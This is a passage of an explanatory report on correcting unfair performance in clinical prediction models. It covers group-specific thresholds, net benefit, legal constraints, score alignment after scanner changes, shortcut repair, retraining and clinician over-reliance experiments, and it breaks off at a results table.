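These conditions are useful because they include staff workload, which most fairness research ignores, but they can be hard to meet. In the worked example, if the two groups are the same size and only the sick patients' scores have fallen, separate thresholds close the gap with an acceptable drop in accuracy, from 83% to 77%, but raise alerts by an unacceptable 34%. If group B is only a quarter of the patients, alerts rise by 17%, and the same correction meets the conditions. A limit on total alerts is therefore easier to meet when the worse-served group is small, although the nurses who care for that group see just as large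 an increase.

Reject option classification would raise alerts by only 3% in the example with equal groups, so workload alone doesn't explain why it should do worse than separate thresholds. The number of groups may be part of the reason. Race, ethnicity and insurance all have more than two categories, and the gaps are unlikely to be the same size in each. A single band can close a gap between two groups, but it can't correct several groups by different amounts. Separate thresholds can, because each group's threshold is set individually.

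The comparison by Dang and colleagues fits this explanation. They tested seven post-processing methods with three types of model on eight datasets, four of them medical, and always divided people into two groups. Reject option classification was among the best, reducing the gaps in sensitivity with almost no loss of balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. A method that sets each group's threshold to match the sensitivity in the whole population did similarly well. Dang and colleagues did not limit alerts, so their results do not contradict those from New York.

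One method in the comparison, which adjusts predicted probabilities to equalise false negatives, left the average gap in sensitivity unchanged and widened the gap in equalized odds. Another, which changes individual flags to balance accuracy against fairness, widened both gaps and reduced performance. A third, which estimates the distribution of scores in each group before setting thresholds, offered the best trade-offs on simulated data. It performed poorly on medical datasets where the disadvantaged group was small, probably because the estimates were unreliable. Dang and colleagues also found that correcting for one attribute, such as sex, could widen the gap in another, such as age. A hospital that measures several attributes, as Mackin and colleagues did with four, should measure them all again after correcting one.

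The New York project has since tried to make the method easier to copy. According to HIMSS's *Equitable Healthcare* (2026), a conference session on the project, the team reviewed the literature and tested the most frequently cited methods before settling on threshold adjustment. In August 2025, Mackin and colleagues published an umbrella review (a review of earlier reviews) of post-processing methods in health care. The project team found the documentation of existing open-source tools sparse and out of date, so it wrote its own code and published it with a guide for hospitals with few resources.

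Such a hospital may also have few cases. With 100 past cases in each of two groups and a true sensitivity of 84% in both, the measured sensitivities would differ by more than five points about a third of the time by chance. So a correction could fail the New York test even though it worked, or pass even though a real gap remained.

### Thresholds that follow benefit and harm

Many statisticians object to choosing thresholds by their error rates at all. Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*, argue that the threshold should depend on how much good treatment does a sick patient and how much harm a false alarm does a healthy one. If missing a sick patient is as bad as nine false alarms, the hospital should flag everyone whose risk is at least 10%, since at that risk there are nine healthy patients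 for each sick one. In general, the best threshold for a calibrated model is

t = harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + benefit of finding a case).

When the benefit and the harm are the same in every group, so is the best threshold. Net benefit measures how well a given threshold does by this standard. It counts the sick patients found and subtracts the false alarms, weighted by their relative harm:

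net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × t/(1 − t).

For 1,000 patients in group B, of whom 100 are sick, and with t at 10%, the options compare as follows when only the sick patients' scores have fallen:

| Correction for group B | Threshold | Risk at the threshold | Sick patients found | False alarms | Net benefit per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 14% | 69 | 143 | 53.3 |
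| Group recalibration | 0.4125 | 10% | 77 | 204 | 54.7 |
| Equal sensitivity | 0.375 | 7% | 84 | 278 | 53.3 |

By this measure, equalizing sensitivity is no better for group B than making no correction, because the extra false alarms cancel out the benefit to the 15 additional patients. Recalibration does slightly better than either. The differences are small, which suggests that a hospital has some room to choose. If the healthy patients' scores have fallen too, the threshold of 0.375 raises net benefit from 62.5 to 68.3, so equalizing sensitivity is then also the best correction for group B.

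Pfohl and colleagues tested their argument on models that estimate the ten-year risk of heart disease and stroke, which doctors use to decide who should take statins. They compared ordinary training with methods that penalise differences between groups or try to improve results for the worst-served group. The fairness methods typically gave no group a greater net benefit than ordinary training followed by a well-chosen threshold. The experiments did not test group thresholds, but the same reasoning applies to them, because a threshold chosen for parity generally differs from the one that best balances benefits and harms.

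This is a serious objection to making parity the goal, but it doesn't rule out group thresholds. When a model is miscalibrated for one group, the net-benefit approach itself requires a different threshold on that group's original scores. Benefits and harms may also differ between groups. The threshold of 0.375 would be right if a missed case in group B were as bad as 13 false alarms instead of nine, perhaps because these patients find it harder to come back when they get worse. Pfohl and colleagues also assume that errors in the recorded outcomes do not differ between groups, and that the hospital has enough staff to act on every flag. If doctors underdiagnose group B, recalibrating to the recorded rates would preserve the bias, as would calculating net benefit from the same records.

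### Parity that helps nobody

A hospital can also close the gap by raising group A's threshold to 0.525. Sensitivity is then 69% in both groups, but the model misses 15 more of every 100 sick patients in group A, and nobody in group B is better off. Philosophers call this levelling down. A fairness gap of zero doesn't show whether the hospital found more patients in one group or missed more in the other.

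Limits on accuracy do little to prevent levelling down. Most patients are healthy, so raising the threshold avoids more false alarms than it adds missed cases. In the example with equal-sized groups, levelling down increases accuracy from 83% to 87%. It also reduces alerts by 22%, which narrowly exceeds New York's limit of 20%. If group A made up a third of the patients, alerts would fall by 15%, and levelling down would meet all three conditions.

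The obvious safeguard is to require that sensitivity not fall in any group, or fall by no more than a small amount the hospital sets beforehand. This would rule out most uses of reject option classification, which lowers sensitivity in one group to raise it in the other. A hospital with a fixed number of nurses to respond to alerts might still accept some loss in group A, but it should say openly that it is dividing a scarce resource between the groups. If the model has become less informative about group B, changing the threshold won't fix that, and the hospital has to look for a better model or stop using this one for that group.

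### Fairer predictions and the patients' outcomes

Even a correction that finds more sick patients may not improve their health. Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) examined this in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, using UTICalc, a calculator that estimates the risk of a urinary tract infection in children under two who have a fever. Children this young can't give a urine sample on request, so a doctor who needs one quickly has to insert a catheter, which is unpleasant for the child. UTICalc recommends the catheter when the estimated risk is at least 2%. Another model then uses the urine test result and recommends antibiotics at a risk of 5%.

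The first version, from 2018, used five facts about the child, including whether the child was Black. In 2020, the developers kept the model but added a notice for cases in which race had changed the recommendation. In 2022, they replaced race with the duration of the fever and any earlier infections. *Designing equitable algorithms* (2023) calls the strategy of limiting the effect of demographic information "blinding". These revisions changed the model's inputs, not its thresholds, but any correction of predictions raises the same question of what happens to patients.

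The 2022 version was much fairer by the equal opportunity criterion, as the difference in sensitivity between Black children and others fell from 44 percentage points to 14. It also changed many recommendations. Of the 112 Black children in the test data, 27 newly qualified for a catheter and 7 no longer did. Of the 180 other children, 8 newly qualified and 35 no longer did.

To estimate what this meant for the children, Anderson and colleagues built a decision tree. It covers the choice of a catheter, the urine test, the choice of antibiotics and the chance that the bacteria resist them. Each path through the tree ends in a utility between 0 and 1. The expected utility, which is the average over all paths weighted by their probability, was 0.950 with both versions. The difference in expected utility between the racial groups shrank from 0.015 to 0.007, but the change was not statistically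 significant (P = .44). Anderson and colleagues conclude that the fairer predictions did not lead to fairer outcomes.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. The utilities come from hospital prices. An emergency visit costs $900, or $1,300 with a catheter, and a missed infection adds a second visit and $4 for antibiotics. The tree gives no separate weight to pain or to lasting kidney damage, which is a large part of why doctors look for these infections. The difference between the groups shrank by about half, but a test set of 292 children may be too small to show whether this was chance. UTICalc shows that a large change in a fairness gap can coincide with a small change in the estimated consequences, but nobody measured whether the children's health stayed the same.

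### When the hospital does not know a patient's group

A group threshold works only if the hospital knows a patient's group when the model produces a score, and records are often incomplete. In the UTICalc test data, Anderson and colleagues had to leave out 92 of 384 children because of missing values, including 32 whose race was unknown.

Sensitivity falls only slightly if a few patients' records don't state their group. If the hospital in the worked example applies the old threshold of 0.45 to patients whose group is unknown, sensitivity in group B falls from 84% to 82.6% when this affects one in ten of the group's patients, and to just under 80% when it affects three in ten. The larger danger is that patients with incomplete records may also be the ones the model serves worst, since fragmented care can cause both problems.

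One method Dang and colleagues tested does not require the patient's group. It searches for kinds of patients whose predictions are systematically wrong and corrects those predictions step by step. It severely reduced performance on the medical datasets, so it is not yet a good substitute for methods that use the group.

Yaseliani and colleagues used group data to choose thresholds but not to apply them. They tested this on a model that predicts opioid use disorder, using a US survey of 32,893 people. For each of five attributes, including sex, race and income, they tried thresholds from 0 to 100 in steps of 0.1. They discarded those with a sensitivity below 70% or an accuracy below 50%, and kept the one with the most balanced error rates. The five thresholds could classify the same person differently, so they combined the results in a weighted vote. With one of their two neural networks,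 the vote identified 38 of the 41 people with the disorder in the test data, at 90% accuracy. They report that the disparity by race fell by 42% with this network. But only 17 Black respondents in the survey had the disorder, and a fifth of the survey was used as test data, so the 42% figure probably depends on three or four people.

### Whether the law allows it

With group thresholds, the hospital treats two patients with the same score differently because of their group. If the groups are racial, this may be unlawful even when the purpose is to correct a bias.

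In the United States, the most relevant law is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which prohibits discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. Its implementing regulation, set out in the *Notice of Final Rule* (2024), covers "patient care decision support tools", which include clinical models. According to The Salus Group's *HHS Issues New Rule to Strengthen Nondiscrimination Protections*, organisations under the rule must take steps to identify and mitigate discrimination when they use these tools.

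In October 2025, a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS, 2026) announced in June 2026 that the core protections remained in effect, and its Federal Register notice (2026) confirms that the rule's other provisions are still in force. The duty concerning decision support tools therefore appears to have survived. That does not settle whether a race-specific threshold is a lawful way to fulfil the duty, since the same law forbids discrimination by race.

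Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, colour and national origin, has changed more. KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a 2026 final rule under which HHS no longer relies on disparate impact, meaning harm to one group from a policy that formally treats everyone alike. A single threshold that misses more Black patients than white patients is an example of such a policy, but a race-specific threshold is not, because it explicitly treats patients differently by race. The rule therefore seems to weaken the legal pressure to correct a racial gap without making it legally safer to use race to correct it. HHS is also enforcing both Title VI and Section 1557, and in September 2026 it found violations of both in admissions to Duke University's medical school, though that case did not concern clinical tools.

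Some corrections carry less legal risk. Section 1557 does not list insurance as a ground of discrimination, so Mackin and colleagues' correction to the readmission model raises fewer legal questions than their correction to the asthma model. A hospital could also lower the threshold for everyone. In the worked example, if only the sick patients' scores have fallen in group B, a common threshold of 0.375 gives a sensitivity of 93% in group A and 84% in group B. The gap in sensitivity shrinks from 15 points to 9, neither group's sensitivity falls, and the hospital does not need to know anyone's race. But if the groups were the same size, staff would have to handle 67% more alerts.

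## Changing the model: fine-tuning and retraining tested on past patients

When a model has become worse at telling sick from healthy patients in one group, changing the threshold for that group only trades missed cases for false alarms. Reducing one without increasing the other requires changing the information the model extracts from an image or record. The first option in the table adjusts the scores without changing the model's parameters, and each later option changes more of the model.

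| Change | Data needed | Cost | What it can repair | What it can't repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Align the scores | A few hundred recent cases, without outcomes | Very low | Scores that have all moved up or down, as with a new scanner | A lost ability to separate sick from healthy |
| Refit the output layer | Hundreds or thousands of cases with outcomes | Low | Too much weight on a misleading feature | Features that the model never learned |
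| Fine-tune more layers | Often thousands of cases with outcomes | Moderate | Features that suit the old hospital better than the new one | Gaps in groups with very few cases |
| Update continually | A steady supply of outcomes | Moderate, but recurring | Gradual or repeated changes | Changes that outpace the outcomes |
| Retrain fully | The original data and new data | High, with complete retesting | Most changes, including new inputs | Gaps in groups with very few cases |

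All but the first learn from recorded outcomes, so they repeat any bias in who received a diagnosis.

### Aligning scores after a change of scanner

When a clinic replaces its mammography scanner, the new images can push a model's scores up or down. The old threshold then flags too many women or too few, and the clinic can't tell which until biopsy results arrive. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, corrected such changes without diagnoses:

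1. Collect the model's scores for past patients on the old scanner and recent patients on the new one.
2. Work out what share of each set lies below any given score.
3. Replace each new score with the old score that has the same share below it. If 90% of scores are below 0.70 on the new scanner and below 0.45 on the old one, 0.70 becomes 0.45.

The model's threshold was set on 3,221 British cases from one manufacturer's scanner. On Hungarian cases from another manufacturer's scanner, the model still ranked patients well, but Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) was only 0.30 at the old threshold. Alignment raised it to 0.65. On two further makes of scanner, alignment restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity but left the index almost unchanged, at about 0.6. As few as 250 recent cases were enough for alignment. In simulations of a gradual switch between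 scanners and of a software update that sharpened the images, realigning on the previous two weeks of cases kept the balance steady.

Alignment keeps each scanner's scores in the same order, so it can't raise AUROC on that scanner. It also assumes that the disease is about equally common before and after the scanner changes. Suppose the model flags 10% of women on the old scanner, and the clinic puts the new one in a district where cancer is twice as common. Alignment makes the model flag 10% there too, so it will miss many of the additional cancers. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) warns that a model needs recalibration when prevalence changes and that a decision rule tuned earlier may no longer be suitable. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest monitoring who the patients are, and perhaps delaying each correction by a few days so that staff can look for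 other causes.

They measured performance overall and by scanner, but not by patient group. If one group mostly uses the clinics with the new scanner, alignment could remove a performance gap between groups, or create one if that group has a higher rate of cancer.

### Shortcuts, and a two-stage way to avoid them

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanied the disease in its training data but isn't a sign of it. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) gives the examples of pen marks around skin lesions, the patient's position in X-rays for COVID-19, and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. Such a model does well only on patients for whom that link holds. Dombrowski, Prenner and Kainz (2024), in *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis*, explain that models may rely on such features even over more predictive clinical ones,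 because they are easier to learn. It is harder to decide whether age, sex and skin tone are shortcuts. Melanoma, for example, is more common in people with lighter skin, so a model that ignores skin tone may do worse.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure at a Michigan hospital. From a chest X-ray alone, a neural network could identify a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.96 and obesity with an AUROC of 0.91, but race with an AUROC of only 0.66. They then built training sets with an extreme skew. In one, all the patients with heart failure were 63 or older and all the others were younger. A network trained on this set detected heart failure with an AUROC of only 0.66 in 111 test patients, among whom age and heart failure were unrelated.

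To correct the bias, the researchers first trained every layer of the network to recognise pneumonia, in patients whose pneumonia was unrelated to age. Then they froze all layers except the last, which combines 1,024 features into a score, and trained that layer to recognise heart failure on the skewed data. Signs of age were of little use for recognising pneumonia in the first stage, so the frozen layers passed fewer of them to the last layer. The AUROC rose to 0.84.

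Before the first stage, the network had also trained on two large public collections of X-rays. The middle column below shows how well the network performed with that earlier training when Jabbour and colleagues then tuned all its layers on the skewed data.

| Attribute linked to heart failure in training | Ordinary training | Public X-rays first, then all layers | Two-stage remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
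| Age | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Sex | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Obesity | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Race | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Pacemaker | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

For sex, race and pacemakers, most of the improvement came from the public X-rays. For age and obesity, freezing the layers and training on pneumonia seem to have contributed more, but there were so few test patients that the estimates are uncertain by about ten points in either direction.

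The remedy also weakened the shortcuts but didn't remove them. The heart failure score still predicted whether a patient was 63 or older with an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.81 after ordinary training. In experiments with an artificial shortcut, the benefit shrank when pneumonia was also strongly linked to the shortcut. A hospital would therefore need a related diagnosis without the same bias, which may be hard to find. Jabbour and colleagues reported AUROC for all test patients together, so the study doesn't show whether the gap between older and younger patients closed.

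### Refitting the last layer of a finished model

A hospital with a biased model needs a repair that starts from that model. Last-layer retraining, named after the paper *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), keeps every layer except the last, which is refitted on a small dataset in which the shortcut and the disease are unrelated. The argument is that the network has learned the real signs of disease along with the misleading ones, but weighs them badly.

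Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested last-layer retraining on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the harmless lesions had a coloured patch stuck on the skin beside them, and none of the cancers did. The researchers pasted patches into some of the cancer images, then refitted the model's last layer on a balanced set drawn from 240 images. On images without a patch, the model then recognised 86% of cancers, up from 64%, but 78% of harmless lesions, down from 94%. Overall accuracy fell from 90% to 87%.

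Part of this change may amount to a lower threshold for calling a lesion cancerous, since cancers made up 12% of the original training images but half of the balanced set used for refitting. The model also kept some neurons that responded to the lesion when it appeared alone but to the patch when one was present. A new last layer can change how much weight these neurons get, but it can't separate the two signals they combine.

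Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, found an even simpler repair for the chest drain shortcut. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.23, far worse than guessing, on patients for whom the drain was misleading, meaning those with a collapsed lung or a drain but not both. Its scores reflected how common collapsed lungs had been among training patients with and without drains. If 75% of patients with a drain and 25% of those without one had a collapsed lung, an image that is otherwise neutral scores 75% with a drain and 25% without one. Kina and Petersen recalibrated both groups to one common prevalence, which turns both of these scores into 50%.

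AUROC for the misleading cases rose to 0.73. For the other cases it fell from 0.995 to 0.73, because the drain no longer helped predict the answer. On a combined measure of the two, recalibration scored 0.73 and refitting the last layer 0.56. This recalibration differs from ordinary recalibration by group, which would preserve the difference in prevalence that causes the problem. It requires the hospital to know who has a drain. The main test set held only 100 images. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) notes that methods that rebalance the training data similarly tend to need a label for the shortcut, as well as enough variety in the data.

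Both studies compared patients with and without an artefact in the image. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) looked at race and sex as well as the angle of the X-ray. The team kept a large pretrained network frozen and trained three kinds of small addition to it, using 332,249 images. AUROC for pneumonia was 0.79 with the simplest addition and 0.86 with the most complex, which had 38 million parameters. The gaps between groups did not consistently shrink. Racial gaps, for example, narrowed for lung lesions but widened for pneumonia. Versions that carried more information about race did not have larger gaps, so a developer can't predict the effect on fairness from a model's accuracy or from how much information about race it carries.

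### Updating with local and recent data

A hospital's tests and patients also change in ways unrelated to images. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) studied 143,049 patients on the general medical wards of seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Every 24 hours, the study's neural network used 91 inputs, including laboratory tests and transfusions, to predict whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks.

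To detect a shift without waiting for outcomes, the researchers compared the distribution of the model's outputs between two sets of patients. At one hospital, the method detected changes in how often doctors ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. It found no shift when two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive troponin test. The shifts reduced the model's performance much more for some patients than for others. After the change in BNP testing, AUROC fell by 0.26 for patients with diseases of the nervous system, and after the change in D-dimer testing, it fell by 0.16 for those with digestive diseases.

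Subasri and colleagues then tried several repairs. Training on all seven hospitals raised AUROC by 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Training only on community hospitals raised it slightly more at those hospitals, by 0.05. Fine-tuning on increasing amounts of community data made the model progressively worse at academic hospitals. A vendor that updates a shared model with data from its largest customers could make it worse for the others in the same way.

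To handle changes over time, they tested continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new patients after launch. When they replayed patient data from March 2019 to August 2020, updates triggered by a detected shift worked better than updates at fixed intervals. The best version updated every 120 days, using the previous 60 days of data. Longer training made the model fit the recent data too closely and caused catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned from earlier data.

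The paper reports a gain of 0.44 in AUROC over a frozen model during the pandemic, which is probably a misprint. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the frozen model would have scored 0.56 at best, hardly better than guessing. The other repairs gained 0.04 or 0.05. The main article reports the benefit of continual updating only for all patients together, although it measured the damage from shifts by age, sex and diagnosis, so it doesn't show whether performance recovered for the patients most harmed by a shift. Like the other tests on past patients, this one could not show the error amplification that retraining caused in simulations.

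An update can also fail because developers misjudge what changed. *The silent trial* describes a model that detects obstructed kidneys in young children. Its performance dropped sharply when researchers ran it on new patients. These patients were younger (35 weeks on average, compared with 61), more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right, and their images looked different. The researchers added age and kidney side as inputs to the model. AUROC improved slightly and the other measures stayed the same, which suggests that the images were a larger part of the problem.

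### Why an update can harm a small group

Training normally reduces the average error over all patients, so it can favour the majority, as recalibration may have done in veterans' surgery. For example, if group A makes up 90% of patients and group B 10%, an update that lowers group A's error rate by one percentage point and raises group B's by five still reduces the average by 0.4 points.

Dombrowski and colleagues note that this can happen even when the training data represent the population perfectly, because the best dividing line between sick and healthy may differ between groups. They also cite evidence that networks learn difficult and under-represented features late in training. A short update guards against forgetting, but it may therefore end before the network has learned what is new about a small group.

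Using only recent data makes the imbalance worse. The Toronto hospitals admitted an average of about 2,200 of the study's patients every 60 days. If 7% of those patients belonged to a small group and one in ten of that group died, the update would include about 15 deaths from the group. The model could learn little from so few deaths, and they would be far too few to check its sensitivity. A longer window would include more of these patients but also more outdated records.

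### Updates that take groups into account

One way to protect a small group is to add a penalty for differences between groups to the training objective. Kina and Petersen did this in a second method, which minimises

ordinary loss + λ × ½(d₁ + d₀).

Here d₁ is the standard deviation of the groups' average scores among patients with the disease, d₀ is the same for patients without it, and λ is the weight of the penalty. If sick patients score 0.6 on average in group A and 0.4 in group B, and healthy patients average 0.2 in both, d₁ is 0.1 and d₀ is 0. The penalty is zero when patients with the same true outcome have the same average score in every group.

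Small groups make this difficult because networks learn from small batches of patients, and a batch with no sick patients from group B can't be used to estimate their average score. If 7% of patients are in group B and 10% of those are sick, only about one in five batches of 32 contains a sick patient from group B. Kina and Petersen therefore also tried storing the scores of all training patients and calculating the averages from those. Both versions clearly outperformed the other training methods they tested on the chest drain problem.

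In *SWiFT*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed a similar correction for a finished model whose original training data are no longer available. They first estimate how much each parameter contributes to the difference between groups and how much it contributes to correct predictions. They then fine-tune the feature layers, making larger changes to the parameters that contribute mainly to the difference, and then reset and retrain part of the output layer. This takes only a few passes through a dataset at most a quarter the size of the original training set.

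Yan and colleagues tested SWiFT on four sets of skin images and two of chest X-rays, measuring gaps by sex, age and skin tone. It reduced bias and did better than nine other methods on both fairness and accuracy. But the new dataset has to contain equal numbers from each group. If a hospital has only 100 suitable patients from the smaller of two groups, it can use only 200 patients in total. Yan and colleagues also repaired each model only once, whereas a hospital whose patients keep changing would have to repeat the process.

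In *From Detection to Mitigation*, Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) replaced the last layer of a chest X-ray network with boosted decision trees, a series of small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones. This meant retraining about 20,000 parameters instead of 8 million. They chose settings based on overall performance minus the performance gaps by sex, age and race. The gaps shrank most when they also used active learning, which adds the images with the least certain predictions to the training set. This held for both the Californian X-rays used in training and X-rays from Boston.

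In one example, among women with fluid around the lungs, the share the model missed fell from 15.9% to 14.9% for white women and from 15.4% to 14.3% for Black women, but rose from 13.6% to 13.9% for Asian women. The largest gap shrank from 2.3 percentage points to 1.0. Only 7% of the Californian images came from Black patients, so these differences may be partly due to chance. The main measure of performance, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, also tends to be higher where a disease is more common. An enlarged heart appeared in 18.3% of Black patients' images and 11.5% of white patients', so some of the racial gap may reflect prevalence.

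Other comparisons are less encouraging. *Hybrid Vision Transformer_GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X_Ray Diagnosis* (2026) compared six strategies for reducing bias and found that the variation in AUROC across groups did not differ significantly between them (P = .32). *Stride-Net* (2026) reports that an earlier method for reducing underdiagnosis made groups more equal partly by lowering sensitivity in the groups the model had served well. Penalties on differences between groups therefore need the same safeguard against levelling down as group-specific thresholds do.

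### Who may change the model

A hospital that developed its own model can try any of these repairs, but one that bought its model usually has to ask the vendor for any change beyond adjusting the scores or thresholds. If the vendor replaces the model for all its customers, each hospital has to test the new version on its own patients, because an update that helps on average may not help at that hospital.

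Regulation also limits how vendors can change a model. In the United States, many diagnostic models are medical devices, and a significant change to one can require a new review by the FDA. A manufacturer can avoid repeated reviews with a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. The FDA authorises the plan together with the device. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* describes similar advice for models that keep learning, under the older name "algorithm change protocol". The protocol should specify when to retrain and how to validate the model after each update.

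Even score alignment needs such an agreement if it runs automatically. Roschewitz and colleagues write that manufacturers must negotiate it with regulators and provide human oversight, and that it doesn't replace regular audits. Subasri and colleagues think the rules on continual learning are unclear about which parts of an authorised system may change.

*MLHOps* (Khattak, Subasri and colleagues, 2023) contrasts manual updating, which is infrequent and usually done without rigorous monitoring, with automated systems that retrain and release a model whenever a trigger occurs. Automated systems need continuous checks, but only 7 of the 87 publications reviewed in *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026) described fairness monitoring after deployment.

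A change control plan could block any update that lowers sensitivity by more than a set amount in any group. This rule would be hard to enforce for small groups, because a hospital may need years of cases to detect a five-point gap. If the model changes every 120 days, the hospital will have replaced it several times before it has enough cases to evaluate the first version. It would have to update less often, pool its results with other hospitals that use the same version, or accept that it can detect only large drops in sensitivity.

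## Experiments with clinicians and patients: over-reliance, mistrust and explanations

A model that satisfies equal opportunity, meaning it has the same sensitivity in every group, can still lead to unequal care, because an alert helps a patient only if a clinician acts on it. Suppose 100 patients in each of two groups have sepsis, the model flags 80 in each group, and clinicians would treat none of these patients without an alert. If clinicians act on 90% of the alerts in group 1 and 70% in group 2, they treat 72 patients in group 1 and 56 in group 2, a gap of 16 percentage points.

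Lowering the threshold for group 2 can't close this gap, because clinicians would treat only 70 patients even if the model flagged all 100.

Over-reliance can also widen the gap between groups in how many cases are found. Suppose a model's sensitivity is 80% in group 1 and 60% in group 2, and clinicians who examine everyone carefully would find half of the cases it misses. Together, clinicians and the model would find 90 of 100 cases in group 1 and 80 of 100 in group 2. If clinicians stop looking whenever there is no alert, they find only 80 and 60, and the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 20.

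Researchers mostly study these responses with vignettes, which are short descriptions of patients, often with test results or images. They know the right answer for each one and randomly assign which model output each clinician sees, so they can attribute differences in the clinicians' decisions to the output.

### How readily clinicians follow wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, takes its clearest estimate of automation bias from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and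 from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. If junior staff read most of the scans at the hospitals that serve one group of patients, the same faulty model would presumably harm that group more.

Similar errors occur with language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group with error-free suggestions and 73.3% in the other group, an adjusted difference of 14 points. These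 averages cover all six vignettes, so if the planted errors affected only the three vignettes that contained them, scores on those three were about 28 points lower.

Doctors and models can make the same mistake independently, so a doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion is not always over-relying on it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients while an AI assistant followed the conversation and generated possible diagnoses. In a randomly chosen subset of consultations, the doctor couldn't see these diagnoses. When the assistant was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched its suggestion in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% where it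 was hidden.

The assistant's influence can explain only the 17-point difference, which may be due to chance (P = .09). The assistant also increased the share of consultations in which the doctor's top three diagnoses included the right one, from 62.3% to 74.6%. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

Most of these errors were isolated. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* argues that systematic errors need separate study. A biased model repeats the same mistake for the same kind of patient, so clinicians could notice it more easily or could learn to make it themselves.

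### The case for explanations, and a direct test

A score of 85% for pneumonia doesn't show whether the model detected an infection in the lungs or just that the patient is old. Supporters of decision explanation argue that clinicians who see the reason for a score can compare it with what they know about the patient, follow the output if the reason is sound, and reject it if the model used a shortcut. This would protect patients from a biased model even if nobody knew beforehand which group it served badly, and the hospital wouldn't need to change the model. Explanations could also reduce mistrust, since staff who have begun to ignore alerts about one group could see when an alert is well founded.

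Malcom and Smith note in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that FDA guidance calls for developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (2025) cites a study by Chanda and colleagues in which explanations designed for dermatologists increased their diagnostic accuracy, confidence and trust. But more trust is an improvement only when the model is right, so explanations protect patients from a biased model only if they make clinicians trust its wrong outputs less.

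Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether explanations do this. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part in an online survey of patient vignettes. Each vignette gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray of a patient with acute respiratory failure. Participants judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

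Participants first assessed two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. In a final vignette, they received advice from a hypothetical colleague instead of a model. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see predictions alone.

Each participant saw one of three biased models, which are described in the trial's registration (MedPath's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*). The first always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The second always gave a high likelihood of heart failure for patients with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the third a high likelihood of COPD whenever the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. In each case, predictions for the other two diagnoses came from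 the standard model.

| Output shown | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline, in points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with explanation | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

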